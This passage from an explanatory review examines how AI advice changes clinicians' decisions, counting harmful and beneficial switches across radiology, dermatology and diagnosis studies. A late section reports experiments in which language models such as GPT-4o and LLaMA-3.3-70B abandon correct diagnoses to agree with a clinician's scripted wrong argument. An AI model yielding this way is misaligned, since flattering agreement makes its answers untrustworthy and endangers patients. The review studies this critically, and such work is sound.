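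The 4.8-point fall in accuracy is also uncertain, because the published counts are inconsistent. When the AI was wrong, they give 52 correct final answers out of 92 for all participants, but 26 for students and 22 for radiographers, which add up to 48. Pooling the answers instead of averaging over examinations gives a fall of about 1.5 points if the total is 52 and about 6 points if it is 48.

### Explanations that persuade

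Developers offer heatmaps so that readers can judge whether the AI relied on the right part of the image. In the X-ray study, heatmaps lowered students' accuracy on abnormal limbs from 63.3% to 50.7%. Seeing the AI's verdict afterwards reversed most of that drop. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps with other kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

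In the first of their two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was always right on 10 of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

| What lay people saw | Change when AI was right, in points | Change when AI was wrong, in points | AI accuracy at which the two cancel |
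|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The last column, which divides the loss by the sum of the gain and the loss, hardly varies. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, without making them noticeably better at telling which it was. People who read explanations would have lost the most with an AI that was right half the time, but because this one was right 83% of the time, they gained the most overall, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the AI's answer.

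Those totals give every mistake equal weight. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles, so it is less valuable if a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task: naming the skin condition in each photograph from a list of hundreds. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

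The data don't fully support that conclusion. The physicians started with few right answers, so abandoning all of them would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one would also have followed bad advice without any effect on accuracy. Accuracy could therefore have stayed steady because physicians resisted wrong advice, or because they mostly didn't know the answer with or without it.

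Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from difficulty. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were never right on an image the AI got wrong. This measure doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer, and students presumably know fewer answers. Each participant saw only two or three images with wrong advice, so a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of them roughly three times in four and count as deferential. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, nevertheless presents the difference between students and physicians as evidence that resistance grows with clinical experience.

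The physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), although the explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. A physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test, but the experiment did not allow this.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

An AI system can also mislead by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked. *Radiology*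 published the full study in July 2026.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. If the medians are close to the averages, the readers gave up at least 45% of their correct detections. That is a very high harmful-switch rate, though some of these switches would have occurred in any second reading, even without AI. The readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, which would fit a less thorough search after the AI had marked nothing at the right spot.

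Specificity, however, rose from 21% to 39% on the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, so readers raised fewer false alarms despite the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had placed three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A score of 35 might well reassure a reader who was already worried, in which case the AI's incorrect marks moved the reader toward the correct judgment.

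A simpler explanation for both results would be that the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the AI marked. The natural check is their accuracy on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, which general reluctance should also have lowered. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues found changes in eye movements only where the AI was wrong, which is some evidence against a general shift.

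The study improves on an influential 2023 mammography experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch. His team made up the advice, a category on the standard BI-RADS scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and presented it as an AI system's. Accuracy dropped sharply at every level of expertise when the category was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). But the readers didn't record answers before seeing the advice, so the drop can't be converted into a harmful-switch rate.

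### How radiologists weigh a probability

Many AI systems output a probability instead of a verdict, so the clinician has to decide how far to adjust their own estimate towards it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured this adjustment in the 227 radiologists whose average accuracy Martin later re-analysed. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without the AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm dates from 2019, so its accuracy is mostly of historical interest, but the results on how radiologists used it may be less dated.

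The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved them about 18% closer to it, and yet on average their own estimates got no better. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Their model is, in outline:

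log odds after advice = *w*₁ × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *w*₂ × (log odds before advice)

Both weights equal 1 for the ideal reader. For the radiologists, *w*₁ was 0.26 and *w*₂ was 0.87, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. If the initial estimate of an abnormality is 20% and the AI's output should multiply the odds by eight, the ideal reader would move to 67%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would move only to 34%, leaving out the model's constant term.

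Because of this caution, radiologists miss some beneficial switches, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes made their decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who gives full weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's will, on average, decide at least as well as they would without the AI. Such a reader adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so they change a decision only when the ideal reader would change it too.

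The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious, and the AI usually outputs 60% for shadows like it but outputs 30% this time. Because 30% is high for an average X-ray, it looks like mild support for the suspicion. But it is low for an X-ray with such a shadow, so the ideal reader would become less suspicious. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates where the ideal reader would have lowered them.

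Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what this mistake should do to them:

| Predicted effect of seeing the AI's estimate | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the experts' diagnosis, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 24.7% | −11.1 |
| Could go either way | 53.8% | +3.3 |
| Deterioration | 21.5% | +4.3 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to almost exactly zero. This average combines a large improvement in a quarter of the readings with a smaller loss spread over the rest. The losses were concentrated where the AI was unsure, or where the radiologist had been confident, before seeing the AI's estimate, that nothing was wrong.

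This led Agarwal and colleagues to propose that radiologists and AI should mostly work on separate cases. When the AI predicts with high confidence that an abnormality is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its estimate. When its prediction is uncertain, a radiologist does better without seeing the estimate. In their calculations for one common abnormality, the AI alone decides nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists decide about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate.

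Splitting the cases prevents harmful switches by removing the second opinion, but then the second party can't catch the first one's error. It is the better choice only as long as readers combine the evidence badly. If the radiologists in the experiment had combined it correctly, the same calculation would have assigned many more cases to a radiologist with AI. Training might help readers do this, but the experiment did not test it. Paying for accuracy probably won't help, because Agarwal and colleagues offered some randomly chosen radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and it made no significant difference. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but a sense of responsibility may work differently from a bonus.

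### What experience protects against

Wrong verdicts reduced the radiographers' accuracy in the X-ray study by less than half as much as the students'. A mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology also found that experience helped. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms with AI output, some of which the researchers had manipulated. Without heatmaps, the least experienced pair made biased decisions in 41.7% of the manipulated cases. With heatmaps, their rate fell to 20.0%, while AuntMinnieEurope puts the most experienced pair's rate at about one in six. Each group had only two readers, so one person's habits could produce a gap of that size.

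Other studies find little or no advantage from expertise. Dratsch's radiologists became less accurate at every level of expertise, and the readers who overlooked so many unmarked cancers in Taib and colleagues' study were screening specialists. A later analysis of the chest X-ray data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted whether AI would help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) made a slightly different comparison, between AI advice with and without explanations, and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between dermatologists' experience and how much the explanations helped them. On average, the explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with them.

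Experience may help most when the AI makes a claim that the reader can check, which would reconcile these results. An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless cyst. When the AI has marked nothing, the reader has no particular spot to check and must keep searching an image that already seems clear. In an editorial on the mammogram study, which Hall summarises, the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that the experienced readers handled false marks well and missing marks badly. Dratsch's experiment fits this explanation less well, because a wrong BI-RADS category is also a claim that an expert could check. Perhaps a grade for the whole breast is harder to refute than a mark on one spot, but no one seems to have compared the two directly.

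Taib and colleagues' readers had plenty of experience with images but little with the AI system. More exposure to a system could teach readers where it fails, but Clauser worries that radiologists who are used to a good system will overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

### From test sets to ordinary work

The AI was wrong on 43% of the X-ray examinations because it was a weak system, and on 47% of the mammograms because Taib and colleagues had deliberately included many of its errors. Their 60 mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Missed cancers are much rarer in ordinary screening. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, readers found five or six cancers per 1,000 women, so 60 mammograms picked at random would usually contain no cancer.

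Arithmetic can correct for the share of wrong advice. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer and an AI system misses six of the cancers. If the readers' sensitivity on those six falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about two more cancers. If the AI's marks raise their sensitivity on the other 54 by only four points, they find about two more. So AI advice can help overall even if it makes readers much worse at finding the cancers the AI misses. The findings of Taib and colleagues therefore don't contradict those of another study that *Radiology* published one week later. In that study, as AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out, AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

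But this correction assumes that readers respond to wrong advice in the same way when it is rare, which may not be true. People who see repeated errors become wary. In the X-ray study, trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups after only three examinations. A screening reader who goes weeks without noticing an AI error has less reason to look closely, so *h* on the rare wrong cases could be higher than in the experiments. However, that reader may also have earlier mammograms for comparison and a colleague who reads the same images, which could lower *h*.

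The benefits may not carry over to ordinary screening either. When working alone, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study wrongly flagged about 11 of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had also marked. The researchers had picked those cases because they were misleading, and readers who know they are taking a test may expect more cancers than usual. Readers in ordinary screening recall only a few women in every hundred, so the AI has far fewer false alarms to prevent.

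## Experiments on physicians who diagnose written cases with AI advice

A physician who reads a written case, with the patient's history, examination findings and test results, has to name one disease out of thousands, whereas a radiologist often chooses between two answers, such as normal and suspicious. Many of the physician's changes of mind therefore replace one wrong diagnosis with another, and these count as neither harmful nor helpful switches. Some researchers recorded each physician's diagnosis before showing the AI's advice and counted harmful switches directly.

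### Two diagnostic programs from the 1990s

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, counted switches in both directions long before language models existed. They recruited 216 people at three American academic medical centres, a third of them faculty physicians, a third residents and a third final-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients and listed possible diagnoses in order. The participant then entered the findings into one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference, read its suggestions and made a new list. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. The study lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists:

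| | Right diagnosis on the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| **Right diagnosis on the first list** | 647 | 117 (harmful switch) |
| **Not on the first list** | 232 (beneficial switch) | 939 |

The programs produced a net gain of 115 correct lists, or 5.9 percentage points. Participants corrected 19.8% of their wrong lists (*b*) but lost 15.3% of the 764 that were correct to begin with (*h*). Friedman and colleagues give these losses as 6.0% of all cases, which makes them look small. At these rates, consulting a program helps only people who start below about 56% accuracy, and these participants started at 39.5%. The students gained more than the residents and faculty. This may be because they had fewer correct lists to lose, and the programs may also have taught them more.

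The table probably misses some harm, because a physician who moved the right diagnosis from first place to fifth, rather than dropping it from the list, would not appear among the 117. No group made a second list without a program, so some of the 117 and some of the 232 may have been ordinary second thoughts.

The programs also relied on participants to enter the findings, so if a participant overlooked one, the program ranked diseases without it. Modern systems mostly process the whole case, which removes this source of shared error unless a doctor types in a summary instead.

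### Specialists who converged on the AI's answers

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 real cases of rare hormonal disease. PULSE drafts a list of diagnoses eight times, merges the drafts into ten candidates, searches the medical literature for each one and ranks them. Its first choice was right in 47 cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the same cases alone, read PULSE's output and then diagnosed them again. Before reading it, they got 142 of 410 answers right (34.6%). Afterwards, each specialist got 39 to 46 of the 82 cases right, so the group's accuracy rose by somewhere between 15 and 20 percentage points.

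Individual specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. Huang and colleagues plot the opposite rate, the share of right diagnoses that each specialist abandoned, in a chart and don't list the numbers. But the accuracies they publish imply a minimum. One specialist was right in 29 cases at first and corrected 25 others. Keeping every right answer would have brought that specialist to 54, yet nobody finished above 46, so at least eight right answers must have been lost. The same reasoning gives a minimum for each of the five:

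| Right at first, of 82 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 16 or more | 8 or more | at least 21% |
| 34 | 17 | 5 or more | at least 15% |
| 29 | 25 | 8 or more | at least 28% |
| 29 | 19 or more | 2 or more | at least 7% |
| 12 | 27 or more | 0 or more | no minimum |

Together, the specialists abandoned at least 23 of their 142 right answers (16%), and the true figure may be much higher. The most experienced, in the first row, abandoned at least a fifth of their right answers. The least successful had few right answers to lose and gained the most.

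Huang and colleagues write that physicians "rarely" switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when PULSE erred. The minimums and the counts of shared errors are hard to reconcile with that. PULSE was wrong in 35 cases, and no specialist got more than three of those right after reading its output. Some of those cases were probably too hard for the specialists anyway, but the pattern suggests that they had largely adopted PULSE's answers, including the wrong ones. All five specialists still got fewer cases right than the 47 PULSE got right on its own.

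The way the study graded diagnoses could inflate the number of switches in both directions. The study used a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether each diagnosis matched the correct one. If a specialist reworded a diagnosis and the model graded the new wording differently, the study would record a switch even though the specialist had changed nothing that matters to the patient.

PULSE also tended to err towards rare subtypes and cancers without enough evidence. For example, long immobility can raise a patient's blood calcium, and PULSE could read this as a sign of cancer. A specialist who gave up the correct, harmless explanation would send the patient for a cancer work-up, which is a less harmful mistake than missing a cancer.

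Six other physicians, three junior specialists and three residents, saw PULSE's output together with the case from the start. They agreed with it less than the first group did. Individuals were right in 3 to 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong, and wrong in 6 to 20 of those that it got right. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the first group's, and one resident reached 51 right answers, four more than PULSE. The lower agreement is surprising, because forming an opinion first is supposed to protect a person's independence. Huang and colleagues suggest that people are drawn towards a second opinion that comes late but treat an early one as just another piece of information. However, the two groups consisted of different people, and the second group recorded no first answers, so nobody can tell how many right judgments PULSE displaced. Establishing whether the order affects agreement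 would take a trial that assigns it at random.

### No harmful switches in 1,680 pairs

In a July 2026 study with a similar design, physicians made no harmful switches. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians in China to diagnose 40 short cases, each describing a different rare disease. Later the same day, the physicians saw a diagnosis and five alternatives from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that these might be wrong, and answered again. They corrected 435 of 872 wrong diagnoses (*b* = 49.9%) and kept all 808 right ones. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.0%.

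The study found no harmful switches, but it gave the physicians very few chances to make one. Claude was wrong in only four cases, and in all the others its advice agreed with the physicians who were right. Most physicians in both seniority groups had misdiagnosed the four cases on their own, so at most 80 of the 808 right answers can have been followed by wrong advice, and the real number is probably much lower.

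If wrong advice followed 80 right answers, the rule of thumb for samples with no errors puts the rate at which it overturned them below about 4%. If it followed only 20, the same rule allows a rate as high as 15%. Li and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that an accurate model can help without doing harm on cases like these, but very little evidence that physicians resist wrong advice.

The clinicians in the hoarseness study changed a few right answers even when the AI agreed with them, but they had waited at least a week before the second round. The orthopaedic physicians could remember what they had written earlier that day. This would have reduced random changes, which makes the absence of harmful switches less surprising. The five alternative diagnoses that Claude listed may also have helped. In one of the four cases that Claude got wrong, the list included the right diagnosis,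 and most of the senior physicians gave it in the second round.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases before and after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by a language model. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high when the list left out the right diagnosis as when it included it, with a confidence interval from 6 to nearly 5,900. Yu and colleagues conclude that lists without the right diagnosis often mislead physicians, but they grouped answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, and such lists are unlikely to improve an answer. The result therefore mostly shows that these lists don't help, and how often they did harm remains unknown.

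The physicians then read the model's step-by-step reasoning and answered a third time, but reading it did not reduce the effect of the bad lists. They also rated those lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the lower ratings could equally reflect hindsight or earlier recognition that the advice was bad.

### A patient with chest discomfort

Treatment decisions have fewer options than diagnoses, so more changes of mind turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video in which an actor described feeling tired and breathless after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, received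 help from GPT-4 on each one, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

That is a net gain of about 35 right answers out of 200. About 90 of the first answers were wrong, so the physicians must have corrected at least 35 of them, or nearly 40%. The published scores don't show whether harmful switches offset any further corrections.

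Much of the gain came from the first question. Only six physicians (12%) initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department, so few could switch from right to wrong. Most wanted to arrange a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many physicians followed that advice. The improvement was smaller on the two treatment questions, where between 48% and 84% of first answers were right.

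Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians are willing to change their decisions on an AI system's advice. The study supports this, but that willingness can make decisions better or worse. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. That wrong answer would have given physicians who had made the same mistake a reason to keep their answer, and the six who were right a reason to change theirs. An update to the model could thus reverse the effect of the review even if the physicians stayed the same.

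### Advice with planted errors

In these before-and-after studies, the model's errors arose naturally, often on cases that were hard for everyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

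Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group given clean advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with clean advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

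These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the gap in top diagnoses on the cases with errors would be about 29 points. If, in addition, only 70% of physicians looked at the advice, the gap among those who looked would be about 41 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who spotted an error in one case might have ignored good advice in the next, and part of the gap would then come from the cases without errors.

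The trial compared groups of physicians and didn't record their answers before they saw the advice, so it can't count harmful switches. The comparison also overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Suppose physicians working alone would be right on 75% of the altered cases, correct advice raises this to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 62%. Of the 28-point gap between the groups, 13 points would be harm from wrong advice and 15 would be the benefit of correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects.

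The result is still worrying because the physicians had trained for this situation and were free to ignore the advice. The study had no untrained group, which might have done worse, so it doesn't show that the training failed. A follow-up study of 72 physicians with AI training, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to be more careful.

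### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

The trial report attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but a wrong recommendation from a respected colleague might have lowered scores just as much. Physicians ask for second opinions because they expect them to be good, and a well-argued wrong diagnosis is persuasive whether a person or an AI wrote it. If this fully explains the result, the trial measured how physicians respond to bad advice in general, rather than a bias specific to AI.

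Testing this requires a control group that reads the same wrong recommendations attributed to a colleague instead of the AI. Other groups would read the right recommendations, attributed to either the AI or a colleague, and one group would get no advice. Every participant would write down a diagnosis before seeing any advice. Automation bias in the strict sense would show up as a higher *h* when physicians believe that the wrong advice came from a machine. An equal *h* would suggest that the effect comes from receiving advice, whatever its source. The experiment would have to be much larger than the Pakistani trial, whose estimate for a single comparison already ranges from 8 to 20 points.

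Using identical wording for advice attributed to an AI system and to a colleague would isolate the effect of the attribution, but it would leave out other differences between them. A colleague can say "I'm not sure about this one", or hesitate in a way that a written recommendation conceals. A second version of the experiment could let colleagues write their own advice and compare its effect with that of the AI's advice when both are wrong. If physicians abandoned more right answers after reading the AI's advice, its style of argument might be the reason.

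Friedman and colleagues' results give the sceptic some support. ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference produced ranked lists of diseases without a chatbot's fluent arguments, yet participants still dropped the right diagnosis from 15% of the lists that had included it. Harmful switches evidently don't require a persuasive style. But those switches include people's ordinary second thoughts, and the advice still came from a machine.

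For a hospital, the answer would matter mainly in choosing a remedy, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off either way. If physicians trust machines too much, teaching them about AI errors could help. If they defer to any confident second opinion, the hospital should look at how it arranges all second opinions, including those from senior staff. Unlike a single colleague, an AI system can also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

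### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians act on information that the AI lacks. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

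Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
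|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels led the average physician to withhold a working drug from about ten more patients in one group than in the other. At the drug's true effectiveness, that means about five fewer recoveries. The physicians' general attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this system was, did not significantly predict how they treated the patients.

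Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the evidence. The ratings in the first experiment suggest more specifically that, by following the label, physicians left too few patients untreated to discover that it was wrong. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three to show what happens without the drug, and they rated the drug much too highly for this group. In the group they thought would benefit less, they treated about 17 patients and left about 13 untreated. This gave them a much better basis for judging the drug, and their ratings were almost perfectly accurate.

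In the second experiment, the physicians treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. They still gave the useless drug a rating of 47, which a lack of evidence can't explain. Many of them probably noticed that treated patients recovered but gave too little weight to the untreated patients who also recovered, a mistake they could have made without any AI.

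In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public did the same task without being told explicitly that the labels came from an AI, and the false labels misled them in much the same way. This is relevant to the sceptic's question about colleagues, but it only hints that the effect doesn't depend on telling people the labels came from an AI, because the two studies tested different people.

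None of these errors counts as a harmful switch, because each physician saw the label before deciding. The task was also unlike clinical work, where a doctor would know more about a patient than the disease's name and a label. Still, the result weakens the assumption that clinicians will correct an AI system simply because they see how patients fare. The physicians saw the outcomes one at a time and had to tally them in their heads. A hospital could do this for them by listing recoveries with and without treatment under each label, and by treating enough patients against the label to make the comparison possible.

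## Tests of AI models whose diagnoses are challenged by clinicians

An AI system can also make the first judgment, with a clinician as the reviewer. Suppose a language model correctly diagnoses a patient with pernicious anaemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12. A clinician replies that the patient has cold agglutinin disease, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and gives five reasons from the test results. If the model then changes its diagnosis to match, it makes a harmful switch.

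Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, staged arguments between a clinician and a model over 61 hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 8 models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much reasoning the model generated before answering. The model first read the case and an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and then wrote its own list. If the model's list included the right diagnosis, the researchers asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. A scripted clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The researchers ran each case 20 times.

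### Models that yield and models that resist

Lopez and colleagues define "corrigibility" as the share of wrong diagnoses that a model corrected after the argument (*b*). They define "susceptibility" as the share of right diagnoses that it replaced with the clinician's wrong one (*h*). Both rates describe only disagreements, because the clinician challenged every answer.

| Model | *b* | *h* | Break-even point |
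|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

Arguing with the model improves its accuracy only if the model was right in a smaller share of the disagreements than the break-even point, *b*/(*b* + *h*). GPT-4o almost always ended up with the clinician's diagnosis, so a doctor who used it to check a diagnosis would mostly get the same diagnosis back. It was almost as likely to agree when the clinician was wrong as when they were right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched to the clinician's diagnosis about four times as often when that diagnosis was right as when it was wrong, so its agreement was much better evidence that the clinician was right.

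Qwen3 Thinking rarely changed its diagnosis. It kept 93.4% of its right answers, but it also kept 88.1% of its wrong ones even though the clinician gave reasons for the right diagnosis and that diagnosis was already on the model's list.

Whether GPT-5 does better with or without reasoning depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with a clinician. If it is right in 50 of 100 disagreements, GPT-5 without reasoning would correct about 43 of its errors and abandon about 23 right answers, for a net gain of 20. With reasoning, it would correct about 13 errors and abandon about 3 right answers, for a net gain of 10. If the model is right in 75 of the 100, the version without reasoning would end up with about 13 fewer right answers, while the version with reasoning would gain one or two.

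Lopez and colleagues attribute the change in GPT-5 to reasoning, which made the model harder to mislead and also harder to correct. But the amount of reasoning seems to have mattered little, since *b* ranged only from 26.3% to 27.5% across GPT-5's reasoning versions, whose settings run from minimal to high. Nearly all of the change was between these versions and the one without reasoning. OpenAI released that version separately for its chat product, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The two Qwen3 models are also separate releases.

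The clinician's side of the argument followed a script that a medical student wrote and a clinician reviewed, and nobody adapted it to what the model had just written. Real doctors might notice a weak point in the model's answer and press it, or drop their own diagnosis after reading a good reply. They would also write less tidily, and Lopez and colleagues expect this would make them less successful at correcting a model's errors.

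### Reasons and bare assertions

The researchers also varied how plausible the wrong diagnosis was. The experts in the published case had found some of these diagnoses hard to rule out and had considered others unlikely. Only an inexperienced doctor would suggest the third kind. In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model switched most often to the most plausible kind. The exception was LLaMA-3.3-70B, which switched at least 95.7% of the time for every kind. GPT-4o adopted 78.5% of even the diagnoses that only an inexperienced doctor would suggest.

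That difference may be partly due to the list that the models were given at the start. The list and the plausible wrong diagnoses both came from the experts' published discussion, but the inexperienced doctor's suggestions did not.

For the most plausible wrong diagnoses, the researchers compared an argument with five reasons to a plain statement of the diagnosis:

| Model | *h* with reasons | *h* without reasons |
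|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 45.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 73.9% |

The two Claude models, by contrast, switched more often when the clinician gave no reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these models could check stated reasons and find fault with them, whereas they treated a bare diagnosis as a clinician's authoritative judgment. The clinician's arguments for the right diagnosis always included reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bare statement would also have corrected more of Claude's errors.

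If the pattern holds, a hospital can't use the same rule for all models. Asking doctors to explain their disagreement would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to abandon correct answers, but GPT-5 more likely to do so.

### A wrong opinion before the model answers

In a separate experiment, researchers gave the model a case and a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, but did not argue with it. They told it to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. To create a wrong opinion, they deleted the right diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with poor ones. They compared the results with runs in which the model saw only the case.

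The incomplete list lowered the share of runs that included the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro's share barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 26.8%, so the list displaced at least half of the right diagnoses GPT-4o would otherwise have included. The complete expert list raised the share by an average of 20.4 points, but a model could achieve that by copying the right diagnosis from the list.

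When a doctor gives a model a list of diagnoses before it answers, the list's influence is harder to notice than when the doctor disputes the model's answer and sees it change. The doctor sees only the final answer, which looks like an independent opinion.

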